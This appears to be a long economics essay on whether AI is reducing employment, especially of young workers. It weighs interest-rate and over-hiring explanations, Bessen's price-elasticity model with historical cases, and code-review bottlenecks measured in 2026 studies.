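Stevens then compared firms that had relied heavily on freelancers before ChatGPT with firms that had used them little. The heaviest users cut freelance spending most, and they added about 3 cents of AI spending for each dollar they cut. The next-heaviest users added 30 cents for each dollar.

Those ratios probably exaggerate how cheaply AI replaces a freelancer, because they leave out spending on other AI suppliers and the time of employees who now do the work with AI. Stevens also notes that the heaviest users' spending on freelancers was already unusually high before ChatGPT and that some decline was likely anyway, since firms that happened to buy a lot of freelance work in early 2022 would tend to buy less later. But the decline fits the view that firms have a given amount of work and look for a cheaper way to do it. Freelancers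 are easier to drop than employees, so a firm could save a good deal of labour this way without reducing its own headcount.

### The case for interest rates and over-hiring

In January 2026, Iscenko and Curto Millet's *Looking for the Ladder* argued that entry-level hiring began to fall too early for AI to have caused it. Both are economists at Google, which sells AI, but others can check the data they use.

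Job advertisements for the occupations most exposed to AI peaked in March and April 2022, months before ChatGPT appeared that November. The US Federal Reserve had begun raising interest rates in March, starting its steepest increase in forty years. By June 2023, almost half of the total decline in employment for young software engineers and customer service workers had already happened. Companies could not build their own applications on ChatGPT's technology until March 2023, and the version with security guarantees for business came out that August. It's hard to believe that firms across the country had redesigned their work around AI by June.

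Iscenko and Curto Millet also argue that the study's narrow age band makes a general hiring freeze look like a loss of jobs specific to young workers. In an occupation with equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65, a year without hiring or firing would shrink the group aged 22–25 by a quarter, because the 25-year-olds would turn 26 and no new 22-year-olds would join. The older groups would stay the same size, because each would gain as many people from the group below as it lost.

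Advertisements for junior and senior posts fell roughly in parallel. If firms were replacing juniors with AI, advertisements for junior posts should have fallen more. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found the same in *Do Job Postings Show Early Labor‑Market Effects of AI?* (Liberty Street Economics, 2026), using a different measure of exposure. In their data, the gap between more and less exposed occupations opened before ChatGPT and stopped growing after 2023.

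Over-hiring is a related explanation. Employment at American software publishers grew by about 10% a year between early 2020 and late 2022, according to Crane and Soto, and has barely grown since. Industries that employ many coders now have about as many jobs as they would if pre-pandemic growth had continued, so much of the slowdown at these firms could be a correction. The tax treatment of software development also became less generous in 2022.

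### The reply

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, answered that the jobs most exposed to AI are, on average, less sensitive to interest rates than other jobs. Construction, for example, is very sensitive to rates but hardly exposed to AI. When they split occupations into halves by rate sensitivity, young workers in exposed jobs did worse in both. In the August update, controlling for rate sensitivity barely changed the 18-point gap.

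This reply depends on an accurate measure of rate sensitivity. The measure is based on interest rate changes before 2020, which mostly affected goods-producing industries, and it does not distinguish young workers from old. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which used data from the government's household survey, found that the measure performed poorly and could not rule out interest rates as a cause.

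When Brynjolfsson and colleagues controlled for each firm's circumstances, the decline became statistically significant only in 2024, and they now think other factors probably caused at least part of the earlier fall. This is a substantial concession on timing, but it helps their case in one way, since 2024 is a more plausible date for AI to have changed hiring. The gap Crane and Soto found for coders also widened mainly from mid-2024.

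They also answered the point about age bands by finding the same divergence among 18-to-21-year-olds and in jobs that don't require a degree, where exposed and less exposed occupations recruit at more similar ages. As for over-hiring, the pandemic boom had lifted exposed jobs by about 13 points relative to the least exposed, but that gain had gone by November 2022. The 17 or 18 points lost since then left young workers in exposed jobs well below their pre-pandemic position.

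### What could tell the two apart

Interest rates stopped rising in 2023 and later fell, while the employment gap kept widening. Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat this as evidence against the interest-rate explanation, but it is weaker than it looks, because a single lasting cut in hiring can widen the gap for years. Suppose, to simplify, that everyone enters an occupation at 22, nobody leaves before turning 26, and firms hire 100 people a year. The group aged 22–25 then has 400 members. If firms cut hiring to 80 a year in 2022 and keep it there, the group shrinks over four years to 380, 360, 340 and finally 320, so the gap grows until about 2026.

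This explanation would also reconcile two results that seem to conflict. The New York Fed's gap in job advertisements stopped growing after 2023, but a steady shortfall in hiring is enough to keep pulling employment down. The explanation doesn't account for why hiring stayed low after rates began to fall. The next year or two of payroll data should be more informative than the last two, because a single cut in hiring in 2022 can't keep widening the employment gap for much longer, whereas a spreading technology could.

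The best estimate of how much interest rates contributed comes from *You're (not) Hired* (Tucker, 2026), which uses government records that match workers to employers. Tucker found that employment of 22-to-24-year-olds fell by 12% over ten quarters in the most exposed combinations of industry and state, mainly because firms hired fewer of them. Interest rates might explain up to a quarter of the relative decline. The rest includes the effects of anything else that hit exposed industries, not only AI.

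The fall in hires that Tucker reports began immediately after ChatGPT appeared, too soon for most firms to have replaced anyone with it. Firms might have frozen hiring in anticipation, but an immediate fall is equally consistent with an unrelated slowdown in those industries.

Comparisons between occupations in the same industry are more useful here, because interest rates and over-hiring mostly affect whole industries. Crane and Soto found that employment growth for coders slowed even after allowing for industry-wide effects. It also slowed in industries that employ few coders, where the tax change should have mattered less. Interest rates also do not easily explain the contrast between automating and augmenting uses of AI, but the household-survey estimate of this contrast was too uncertain to exclude zero.

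The cleanest test would compare firms that adopted AI with similar firms that did not, over time. Brynjolfsson and colleagues can't do this with ADP's data because the firms are anonymous, but other economists have tracked junior hiring at firms that bought GitHub Copilot.

Other studies find weaker evidence that AI is reducing employment. *Canaries in the column?* (Schlicht, 2026) finds that the case for AI as the cause of the fall in United Kingdom vacancies, which have nearly halved since 2022, is much weaker than headlines suggest. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) finds no significant rise in unemployment among recent American graduates in the summer of 2026, compared with earlier summers or with older graduates. That doesn't contradict the ADP results, since a graduate who can't find work as a programmer may take another job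 and never be unemployed.

Interest rates and the end of the pandemic boom probably explain most of the fall in hiring up to 2023. AI is a plausible cause of some of the decline since 2024, especially in the hiring of coders, but nobody has a reliable estimate of how much.

### What the argument assumes about customers

Even if AI caused the whole decline among young workers, it wouldn't follow that firms need fewer people overall. The example firm, with 40 junior and 60 senior engineers, needs 103 engineers if its output grows by 12%. If it then employs 70 seniors and 33 juniors, junior employment falls by about 18%, although the firm has three more engineers than before. The ADP data show a similar pattern, with fewer young workers in exposed jobs but more workers in those jobs overall.

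The claim about juniors therefore requires only that work shift towards senior staff and AI, but the claim about total headcount requires the firm's output to grow by less than its productivity does (8.7% for the example firm).

Assuming a fixed amount of work is reasonable when the volume doesn't depend on price, as with payslips, tax returns and complaints. It is less safe for software, because firms may want far more of it when it gets cheaper. Crane and Soto think this response is more likely in the long run, once businesses have had time to develop new products, so the assumption may hold for a few years and then fail.

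Customers can respond to a firm's lower costs only if it lowers its prices. If a firm with few competitors keeps the savings as profit, it will sell no more than before and need fewer staff, even if its customers would have bought much more at a lower price.

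## The case that cheaper output leads to more hiring

When a firm lowers its prices, it may need more workers or fewer, depending on how much more customers buy. The economist James Bessen described this relationship in a short model in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* (2019) and tested it on two centuries of American manufacturing.

### Bessen's model

Take an industry that makes cloth and pays for nothing but labour. Let A be the cloth a worker makes per hour, w the hourly wage and L the hours of labour the industry uses. Competition pushes the price of a yard down to the cost of the labour in it:

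p = w ÷ A

Customers buy D(p) yards at that price. The industry makes as much as it sells, so A × L = D(p), and therefore

L = D(p) ÷ A

Now suppose productivity rises by 1% and wages stay the same. Each yard takes about 1% less labour, which reduces L. But the price also falls by about 1%, and sales rise by ε%, where ε is the price elasticity of demand. Adding the two effects gives

change in L = (ε − 1)%

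A 1% productivity gain raises employment by about 1% if the price elasticity of demand (ε) is 2, and cuts it by about 0.5% if ε is 0.5. If ε is 1, employment stays the same because the extra demand offsets the labor saved per unit.

In this model, wages are the industry's only cost, so everything customers spend on cloth goes to workers. Employment therefore grows if people spend more in total on cloth after it gets cheaper, and shrinks if they spend less. Faster progress speeds up whichever change the elasticity of demand produces, but doesn't make job losses any more likely.

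### Firms with other costs

Most firms also pay for rent, equipment and materials, and many keep part of any saving as profit. Let s be labour's share of the cost of a unit, and let φ be the price pass-through, so that with φ = 0.5 a 2% fall in cost lowers the price by 1%. Assume the firm still needs the same amount of every other input per unit.

A 1% rise in labour productivity then lowers unit cost by s%, because it affects only the labour part. The price falls by sφ%, and sales rise by εsφ%. Each unit still takes 1% less labour, so

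change in L = (εsφ − 1)%

Employment grows only if ε, the price elasticity of demand, is greater than 1 ÷ (s × φ), where s is labour's share of the firm's costs and φ is the share of the cost saving that reaches customers. If both shares are one half, the threshold is 1 ÷ 0.25 = 4.

| Labour's share of cost (s) | Price pass-through (φ) | Elasticity above which employment grows |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 1 |
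| 70% | 100% | 1.4 |
| 50% | 100% | 2 |
| 50% | 50% | 4 |
| 30% | 50% | 6.7 |

At the example firm with 100 engineers, AI cut the engineering time needed per unit of output from 1 hour to 0.92. Suppose ε, the price elasticity of demand, is 1.5. If engineers are the firm's only cost and it passes the whole saving on to customers, its price falls by 8%, sales rise by 13% and it needs 104 engineers. If engineers are instead half of its costs and it passes on half the saving, its price falls by 2%, sales rise by 3% and it needs 95.

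The threshold applies only to the workers whose productivity AI raises. The firm needs more of its other employees, such as sales staff, whenever sales increase, because their output per hour hasn't changed. The cost of the AI subscription limits hiring because it uses up some of the saving that the firm could otherwise pass on as a lower price.

An elasticity of 4 would be very high for a whole industry. A single firm can face one that high if it cuts its price and its competitors don't, but many of the jobs it adds would then replace jobs at those competitors.

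*Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) simulates a labour market in which firms can fill positions with people or AI. When the elasticity of demand was 1.5, unemployment rose by 7.2 percentage points, and reduced hiring accounted for more of the lost jobs than layoffs did. When it was 4, unemployment rose by 0.7 points, although AI ended up doing about a third of the work in both cases. The simulation can't establish how elastic demand is in real markets, but it gives another reason to doubt that an elasticity just above 1 is enough to protect jobs.

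### Cotton, steel and cars

During the nineteenth century, output per hour in American cotton textiles rose nearly thirtyfold, and consumption of cotton cloth rose a hundredfold. Making 100 times as much cloth at 30 times the output per hour takes more than three times as much labour. Bessen (2015) notes in *Toil and Technology* that power looms alone removed 98% of the labour needed to weave a yard of cloth, yet the number of factory weavers grew. A forecast of weaving jobs made in 1814 from the speed of the new looms would have wrongly predicted a decline.

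The factory figures slightly overstate how many jobs the loom created. Families had woven much of their cloth at home, so some of the new factory jobs replaced unpaid work that nobody had counted. Americans were also getting richer and would have bought more cloth even if its price hadn't fallen.

Employment in these industries later fell. American mills that wove broad fabrics had over 300,000 production workers in 1958 and 16,000 in 2011. The number in steel fell from over 500,000 to 100,000. Imports caused some of the losses, especially from the mid-1990s, but Bessen attributes most of the decline in manufacturing since the 1950s to technology and changing demand. Employment in car-making also rose and then fell, peaking nearly a century after employment in textiles.

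A change in the pace of automation can't easily explain the reversal, because Bessen found that productivity in textiles and steel grew at similar rates while employment was rising and while it was falling. What changed was how customers responded to lower prices. These are his estimates, which he calls very rough:

| Industry | Elasticity early on | Elasticity later |
|---|---|---|
| Cotton cloth | 2.13 (1810) | 0.02 (1995) |
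| Steel | 3.49 (1860) | 0.16 (1982) |
| Cars | 6.77 (1910) | 0.15 (2007) |

By 1995 a 10% cut in the price of cotton cloth would have raised sales by only about 0.2%.

The model's very close fit to the long-run data is weaker support than it seems, because prices, incomes and consumption each moved smoothly in one direction for decades, and several different models could fit such trends. Bessen stresses prices over incomes mainly because prices changed far more. Between 1810 and 2011, income per person rose thirtyfold, while the inflation-adjusted price of cotton cloth fell about a thousandfold.

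### Why elasticity falls as prices fall

In the early nineteenth century a typical adult owned one set of clothes. By the middle of the twentieth, most people had full closets and were using cloth for curtains and upholstery. They already had nearly all the cloth they wanted, so lower prices did little to make them buy more.

Bessen models this by ranking the uses of a product by their value to buyers, who pay for every use worth more than the price. Suppose there are 100 uses for a yard of cloth, worth $1, $2 and so on up to $100. At a price of $80, people buy cloth for 20 of them. A 10% price cut to $72 adds 8 more, a 40% rise in sales. At a price of $20, people buy cloth for 80 uses, and a 10% cut to $18 adds 2 more, a rise of 2.5%. The elasticity falls from 4 to 0.25 with no change in people's tastes.

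Employment in the model follows total spending, which is $1,600 at a price of $80, $2,500 at $50 and $1,600 again at $20. As technology lowers the price, employment first rises and then falls. Bessen showed that the elasticity of demand drops from above 1 to below 1 as the price falls for several common distributions of value, including the normal and the lognormal.

Employment in these industries rose for decades, but the model doesn't guarantee such a long rise. A new technology could cut the price of a service from $80 to $20 within a few years, and the hiring phase would then be short. Partly for this reason, Bessen limits his argument to the next ten or twenty years. He also limits it to jobs that technology automates only in part, because once machines do all the work, extra demand creates no jobs for people. By 2010, automation had eliminated only one of the 271 occupations in the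 1950 census, elevator operator. He made that count before AI agents could complete whole programming tasks.

New uses for a technology can counter saturation by adding to what people want. Bessen observes that past predictions of mass unemployment consistently missed major new applications of technology.

### Bank tellers and cash machines

American banks began installing cash machines in the 1970s and had over 400,000 by the time Bessen wrote *Toil and Technology*. The average urban branch needed 20 tellers in 1988 and only 13 in 2004. But banks opened more branches, increasing the number in urban areas by 43%. Nationally, the number of tellers rose from 500,000 in 1980 to about 550,000 in 2010, according to the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy (2016), although tellers became a smaller share of the workforce. Tellers also shifted from handling cash towards selling financial products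 and getting to know customers.

With 35% fewer tellers in each branch and 43% more branches, the total number of urban tellers would have fallen by about 7%. The new branches made up for most of the lost jobs in those markets, but not all of them, so this case is weaker evidence that automation creates jobs than people often suggest.

It is also unclear whether cash machines caused the new branches. *How Technology Hits Our Local Bank Branches*, by Narayanan, Ratnadiwakara and Strahan, explains that deregulation made the expansion possible and set off a wave of bank mergers in the 1980s and 1990s. *Delivering Deposit Services* (1994), published by the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, reported that banks had not seen the savings they expected from replacing branches with machines, even though the country already had 90,000 machines. Bessen himself writes that banks opened branches to win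 market share, whereas in his cloth model the whole industry sells more because the product is cheaper.

The number of US bank offices peaked at 99,550 in 2009, according to official figures in Finextra's *Branches hold strong in face of digital onslaught*. The FDIC, which insures American bank deposits, reported about 76,000 as of June 2025.

In 2012, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Tellers* projected that the number of bank tellers would rise slightly, from 560,000 in 2010 to 567,300 in 2020. The Bureau expected online and mobile banking to keep customers away from the teller window and branch growth to slow, but it underestimated both effects. Its employment survey found 423,570 tellers in May 2020, a quarter below the projection and down from 607,960 in May 2007. By 2025 the number had fallen to 339,200, and the Bureau now projects 294,500 for 2035.

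Mobile banking is the most likely main cause of the decline in bank branches. Adam Schickling (2026) reports in *Vanguard Chief Economist* that the share of customers who said a branch was their main way of banking fell from 36% in 2007 to 9% in 2025. Narayanan and colleagues found that banks were closing about 5% of branches a year in areas where depositors were quickest to move their money for a better interest rate, and less than 2% where they were slowest. Depositors who move their money quickly also tend to be younger, better educated and more comfortable banking by phone. But the decline began just after the 2008 financial crisis, which gave banks other reasons to cut costs, and some areas already had more branches than they needed.

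### When customers no longer need the service

David Oks (2026), in *Why ATMs didn't kill bank teller jobs, but the iPhone did*, distinguishes cash machines, which did one of the teller's tasks more cheaply while customers still came to the branch, from banking apps, which removed the reason to come. The essay, as quoted in Marcellus' *Long read*, reports that Bank of America cut its staff from 288,000 in 2010 to 204,000 in 2018, although a large bank had many reasons to shrink in those years.

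Bessen's model assumes either that the product has no close substitute or that the substitute's price hardly changes, so it fits the cash machine but not the mobile banking app. Once people could deposit a cheque by phone, they wanted fewer teller visits at any given price, and making tellers more productive could not bring those visits back.

Uplift studies also miss this. A trial can show that support agents work faster with an AI assistant, but if customers start asking their own AI how to fix a fault instead of contacting the company, the trial won't measure the drop in calls.

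Schickling thinks AI is still in its cash-machine phase because employment in the most exposed occupations has generally kept pace with employment in other occupations. That is true of total employment, but the totals can hide the fall in hiring of young workers. The two phases can also overlap. The same chatbot can help a lawyer draft a complaint faster and help someone else draft one without a lawyer.

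### Unmet demand for legal work

Law seems to have a lot of unmet demand, because many people with a good claim can't afford to pursue it. If AI makes lawyers cheaper, those people might hire them, though the evidence so far suggests otherwise.

Zhang, Esposito and Yang (2026), in *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work*, studied civil cases in American federal courts. Among cases not brought by prisoners, the share with at least one party acting without a lawyer stayed between 9.5% and 12.1% for nearly two decades, then reached 16.8% in fiscal 2025. The increase was 6.6 percentage points relative to prisoners' cases in the same districts, or 5.7 after allowing for an earlier upward trend. Increases were especially sharp in several types of case that need a lot of drafting, which fits the idea that chatbots are helping people write their own filings.

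Some of these people would otherwise have hired a lawyer, and others would have given up. Household spending on legal services has stayed above its pre-pandemic trend, so there is no sign that lawyers are losing much paid work. But if the remaining demand came mainly from people who would have given up, AI could meet it without creating any law firm jobs.

Prices at the top of the market have not fallen either. The largest American law firms increased their revenue by 13% in 2025 while their billable hours stayed nearly flat, so clients paid roughly 13% more per hour. Zhang and colleagues suggest that clients who care most about price take routine work to cheaper firms, leaving the expensive ones with clients who will pay more. Demand did grow faster at cheaper firms. Much of this shift began before generative AI, and nobody knows what rates would have been without it. Still, the 2025 rates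 don't support the assumption that premium firms would pass on their savings.

All three researchers work for micro1, a company that publishes tests of legal AI, but the court and revenue figures don't depend on those tests.

### Software and customer support

Demand for software is more plausibly elastic. Many small businesses still run on spreadsheets because custom software costs too much, and large companies keep long lists of features they have no time to build. Firms that spend heavily on AI have often added staff, though this may be because thriving firms can afford more of both. Releasing more software also doesn't guarantee that people will use more of it.

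Direct estimates of the elasticity are hard to find, so in *The AI jobs transition framework*, Alex Martin Richmond (2026) of OpenAI had the company's GPT-5.4 guess how much more of each occupation's output people would want over two to three years if its price fell by 10%. Its guesses put software developers and graphic designers among the most elastic occupations, and firefighters and home health aides among the least. Richmond concluded that 12% of American jobs could grow because of AI and 24% could see employment fall as the work changes. Lawyers might be among those who lose jobs if lower prices attract few new clients.

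These are a model's guesses, and Richmond calls elasticity the "least directly observed object" in the framework. GPT-5.4's figures for teachers ranged from 0.3 to 0.45 in absolute value, well below a published estimate of 0.72 from Wisconsin, although that study measured a school's demand for teachers rather than the demand for education.

Even if these guesses at the elasticity are right, they are too low to guarantee more hiring. The highest is about 1.8, and at that elasticity employment grows only if labour's share of costs (s) times the share of savings passed on to customers (φ) is more than 0.56. A software firm with labour at 70% of its costs would have to pass on at least four-fifths of its savings. If it passed on half, it would need fewer engineers.

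Two studies measure how demand for AI responds to its price, but not whether customers buy more of a company's output when that output gets cheaper. Anthropic (2025) estimated that businesses use its models 0.29% less for a task when the task costs 1% more. *State of AI* (2026), which analysed usage on the AI marketplace OpenRouter, also found that overall demand responds little to price, although some very cheap models attracted so much new use that total consumption rose sharply. A software company might hardly change its use of AI when AI gets cheaper, while its customers buy far more of its software.

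Anthropic's data also show why elasticity is hard to estimate. Before the researchers adjusted for differences between tasks, a 1% higher cost was associated with 3% more use, presumably because people spend most on the tasks where AI is most useful to them. Anyone who compares software prices and sales will have the same problem. The Argument reports that the economist Alex Imas has called for a "Manhattan Project" to collect more real-time economic data.

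Customer support probably has the least unmet demand of the three. Customers usually pay nothing for the call, so cutting the cost of support doesn't lower their price. Extra demand would have to come from the company, which might decide to answer the phone at night or in more languages. Salesforce's deep cut in support staff suggests that at least one large company preferred to keep the savings.

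## The case that tasks AI does not speed up limit the gain

If programmers write code twice as fast, customers don't get twice as much software, because someone still has to decide what to build, check the code and release it, perhaps no faster than before. The saving on the whole product limits how many staff a firm with a fixed amount of work can cut, and how far a firm that hopes to sell more can lower its price. The share of a task-level gain that reaches finished output is called the output pass-through, and there are good reasons to expect it to be small.

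### Weak links

In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer described production as a series of tasks that must all go well. He called this the O-ring theory, after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In it, the qualities of the tasks multiply, so doing one task half as well halves the value of the product, however well people do the others. Charles Jones extended this idea of weak links to whole economies and applied it to AI in 2026.

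How tightly a weak link binds depends on the elasticity of substitution, meaning how easily one input can replace another. Suppose finished software Y takes two equally weighted inputs, code C and review R. Economists often combine them with the formula

Y = [½ × C^ρ + ½ × R^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution. If σ = 0.25, then ρ = −3. Suppose code C and review R both start at 1, so output Y is also 1. If AI doubles the code and review stays the same, the bracket becomes ½ × ⅛ + ½ = 0.5625 and Y rises to 1.21, a 21% gain. As the amount of code grows without limit, the first term goes to zero and Y approaches 1.26, so extra code alone can't raise output by more than 26%.

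Software usually passes through several stages like this. If the output of the first stage goes into a second stage, such as testing before release, with the same weights and elasticity, the 21% gain shrinks to 9%.

The doubling also makes extra review more valuable than extra code. At the start, 1% more of either raised output by 0.5%. Afterwards, 1% more code raises output by 0.11% and 1% more review raises it by 0.89%, so a manager with money for one more person should hire a reviewer.

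The limit on output gains is sensitive to σ. With equal weights, unlimited code raises output by at most 26% if σ is 0.25, by 100% if it is 0.5 and by 700% if it is 0.75. If σ is 1 or more, there is no limit. Jones's version is the 0.5 case, in which fully automating tasks that account for a share s of spending multiplies output by at most 1 ÷ (1 − s). Judging whether bottlenecks matter much therefore requires measuring σ.

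### From lines of code to released software

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) is the most direct attempt to measure this limit. The study followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, where many programmers store and share code, as successive AI tools appeared between 2022 and 2025. It counted each developer's output at six stages: lines of code, files, commits (saved bundles of changes), pull requests, projects, and releases (versions packaged for users).

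Developers tend to adopt a new tool when they are busy, which makes any tool look productive. To deal with this, Demirer and colleagues matched each adopter with a developer who had submitted a pull request on the same date one year earlier, and compared how much each developer's output changed from its earlier level. They went back a year because many apparent non-adopters in 2025 were probably using AI privately.

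They also ran the same analysis on two products without AI. A paid GitHub subscription had no lasting effect on commits. Commits rose by a lasting 23% after adoption of Docker, a tool for packaging software, and Docker may have caused some of that rise. Even if all of it were bias, most of the estimated AI effect on commits would remain, since the estimates for coding agents are several times larger.

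The table shows the effects 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. Supervised agents, such as Claude Code run on the developer's own machine, work while the developer watches. Autonomous agents work on a task independently and then submit a pull request.

| Stage | Autocomplete | Supervised agents | Autonomous agents | Cumulative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +228% | +741% | +658% | about +1,630% |
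| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | about +180% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% | about +150% |
| Projects | +14% | +26% | +14% | about +50% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | not measured | about +30% |

The last column is the sum of the others, so it describes a developer who has adopted every kind of tool. People often misquote its 180% rise in commits and 30% rise in releases as the effect of a single tool. The two figures also cover different tools, because autonomous agents cannot publish releases. Without those agents, commits rise by about 140% and releases by 30%, an output pass-through of roughly a fifth.

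The figure for releases is the least reliable. It covers only the minority of developers who had published something in the weeks before adoption. For supervised agents, it is 29% among Claude Code users and close to zero among users of GitHub's and OpenAI's agents, which could reflect the tools or the people who chose them. Release counts also miss the gain when a team that publishes monthly puts more into each version.

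Demirer and colleagues estimated the elasticity from autocomplete alone, because it helps only with the first stage. An elasticity of 0.25 and a weight of 0.75 on earlier work best reproduced the decline in gains from 228% at the first stage to 10% at the last. With those values, the formula gives gains of 54% for files (51% measured), 30% for commits (36%), 19% for pull requests (11%), 13% for projects (14%) and 9% for releases (10%).

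The fit is good, but a model with two free parameters will often fit five points well. The model also assumes that every stage has the same elasticity and that people put the same effort into the later stages as before. If developers moved some time to review, the true elasticity would be even lower. Demirer and colleagues treat the estimate as suggestive, which seems right.

With the higher weight of 0.75 on earlier work, doubling the code raises output by 43% after one stage and 25% after two, compared with 21% and 9% in the equal-weight example. But over all five steps from code to release, even unlimited code would raise releases by only about 9%. Supervised agents raised releases by 20%, so they must also help with some later stages.

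### More apps, but no more use

Publishing an app does not guarantee that anyone will use it. Demirer and colleagues counted new apps and their users in four marketplaces. New iPhone and iPad apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month before early 2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026. New Chrome extensions more than doubled from their 2023 level, to about 13,000 a month. On Google Play, a long decline in new apps stopped and partly reversed. The number of new apps on SourceForge, an older site for desktop software, did not change.

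Total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any marketplace where the researchers could measure it. On Apple's store, the share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%.

The extra apps may be poor, or people may have limited attention for new software. The data can't separate these explanations, but either would weaken the hope that cheaper software will find enough buyers to keep programmers employed. However, most of these apps come from individuals and small teams. A bank that has waited years for a better loan system will use it when it arrives, and that use wouldn't appear in the marketplaces or in public code on GitHub.

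### Finished work inside firms

Chen and Stratton have the better evidence on companies. The August 2026 version of their paper covers 718 firms that use Jellyfish, a service that tracks the work of engineering teams. Their data include code, calendars and the lists where teams record each bug or feature as an "issue" and close it once the work is live.

After firms adopted coding agents, lines of code rose by 30%, commits by 20% and pull requests by 23%. These gains are smaller than those on GitHub, partly because many people at an adopting firm don't use the tool. The number of issues closed rose slightly, but the rise was not statistically significant, and the estimates rule out an increase of more than 12%. Chen and Stratton trained a model to predict how long each issue would take an engineer, to check whether issues had become bigger, which would hide growth. The average predicted time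 did not change.

Chen and Stratton attribute the gap to code review, which became slower, as noted earlier, and drew more comments.

The 12% limit has since changed. Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, summarises a November update by Chen and Stratton that covers 655 firms up to August 2026. Agents raised lines of code by 44% and closed issues by a borderline significant 13.7%, but pull requests took 56% longer to approve. Bug reports per developer did not change significantly, so the slower reviews may have caught the extra faults.

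On these figures, a little under a third of the increase in code reached finished work. In Anthropic's trial with social scientists, the gain similarly shrank between projects started and papers finished. I'd give the firm data more weight, because closed issues are much closer than commits to what an employer sells.

### Moving people to the bottleneck

The two-input example kept review fixed, but a firm can gain much more by moving coders into review. Suppose it has 50 people writing code and 50 reviewing it, with the same elasticity of 0.25, and AI doubles the speed of coding. If nobody moves, output rises by 21%. If 13 coders become reviewers, it rises by 35%. If coding took no time at all, output would rise by 26% with nobody moving and by about 150% with all 100 people reviewing.

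Firms do seem to be moving people from coding to review. Chen and Stratton estimated in the November update, according to Woodruff, that labour spent on coding fell by 22.7% while labour spent on review rose by 43.4%. If engineers had previously spent about half as long reviewing as coding, those changes would cancel out, and the firm would need as many engineers as before.

Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb's *O-Ring Automation* (2026) adds that workers who hand some tasks to a machine can concentrate on the rest and do them better. In its model, output depends on the qualities of all the tasks multiplied together, so the workers' remaining tasks become more valuable, and pay can rise even as machines take over part of the job. *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market* (2025), by Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues, looked for a related effect in American firms between 2010 and 2023. Firms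 needed less labour in occupations whose tasks were more exposed to AI on average, but the loss was smaller where the exposure was concentrated in a few tasks, because workers could turn to others. Most of that period came before generative AI, whose effects may differ in size.

Firms can ease a bottleneck only so far by moving workers to it. In Chen and Stratton's data, someone who already knew the code did 82.8% of the reviews. Woodruff infers that a firm cannot remove the bottleneck just by hiring, because a new reviewer has to learn the system first. Some delays also lie outside the team, such as a client who takes three weeks to approve a design. Workers may also keep the time they save, and the Korean workers who took most of it as leisure did nothing to ease any bottleneck.

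In *AI boosts worker productivity*, Eastwood reports that Demirer advises managers to make teams smaller and put more resources into the last stages, such as merging, releasing and maintaining software. Managers can retrain developers for that work, hire new people to do it, or keep all their developers and run more teams on more projects. These choices have very different effects on headcount, and the same speedup in coding is compatible with all of them.

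### The order of the steps

The position of the slow step also matters. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) model a job as a sequence of steps. AI can carry out a run of neighbouring steps, which they call a chain, while a person checks only the last result. For example, a data scientist could have AI find the data, analyse it and draft a report, and then read only the report.

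Suppose a job has three steps that each take a person 30 minutes. Instructing AI and checking its work takes 15 minutes, whether it has done one step or all three. AI gets each step right 90% of the time, and the worker tries again after a failure. If the worker checks after every step, the job takes 50 minutes on average. If AI does all three steps before the worker checks, it succeeds on 73% of attempts and the job takes about 21 minutes on average.

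Now suppose AI cannot do one of the three steps, so a person does it by hand. If that step comes first, AI can chain the other two and the job takes about 49 minutes. If it comes in the middle, it splits the chain, the worker has to check twice, and the job takes 63 minutes. AI can do two-thirds of the job in both cases.

Exposure scores count tasks without regard to their order, which affects how much AI saves. Demirer, Horton and colleagues contrast lecturing with tutoring. Much of a lecturer's work that suits AI, such as background research and drafting slides, falls into one block of preparation. A tutor does the same sort of work in short bursts between a student's questions, so giving it to AI saves less.

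One test of the idea combined official American lists of the tasks in each occupation with Anthropic's data on how people use its models. Among occupations with the same share of exposed steps, AI did fewer of those steps where they were more scattered. A GPT model supplied the order of the steps, and nobody checked it by watching people at work, which weakens the evidence.

In this model, change can also be abrupt. In the three-step example, a person working alone takes 90 minutes. Using AI doesn't save time while it succeeds on fewer than half its attempts at a step. Above one half, using AI with a check after each step saves time. Above about 58%, it is faster to have AI do all three steps before a single check. AI's success rate could therefore rise from 20% to 45% with no effect on a firm's work, and a much smaller improvement after that could lead the firm to reorganise the whole job.

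### When AI reviews the code

Code review limits output only as long as people have to do it. If better models take over the checking, that limit could disappear quickly, and today's small gains in finished output would be a poor predictor of later gains.

In the earlier example with two equally weighted inputs, if AI quadruples the amount of code, output rises by 25%, close to the 26% ceiling. If AI then doubles the speed of review, output rises to 142% above its starting point. Plenty of code was already waiting for review, so almost all of the gain in review speed carries through to the finished product.

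Chen and Stratton simulated something similar for the next five years. According to Woodruff, software output in their model rises by 58% by 2031 and then levels off if review stays as it is now, but rises by 341% if review speeds up as fast as coding has. With a range this wide, it is risky to extend any current trend in a straight line.

The limit already seems to be moving. Gains usually shrink between commits and pull requests, but autonomous agents raised commits by 34% and pull requests by 72%, because they produce whole pull requests themselves. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) followed a company that had told its developers to double their output with AI. Each reviewer soon had about twice as many pull requests to handle. Automated review then overtook human review in coverage, and human reviewers increasingly approved code without comment. The company did not have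 to undo or fix more merged changes than before.

This could mean that much human review was unnecessary, or that the faults have yet to appear. The company measured success by the number of merged pull requests, which gave everyone a reason to approve them quickly.

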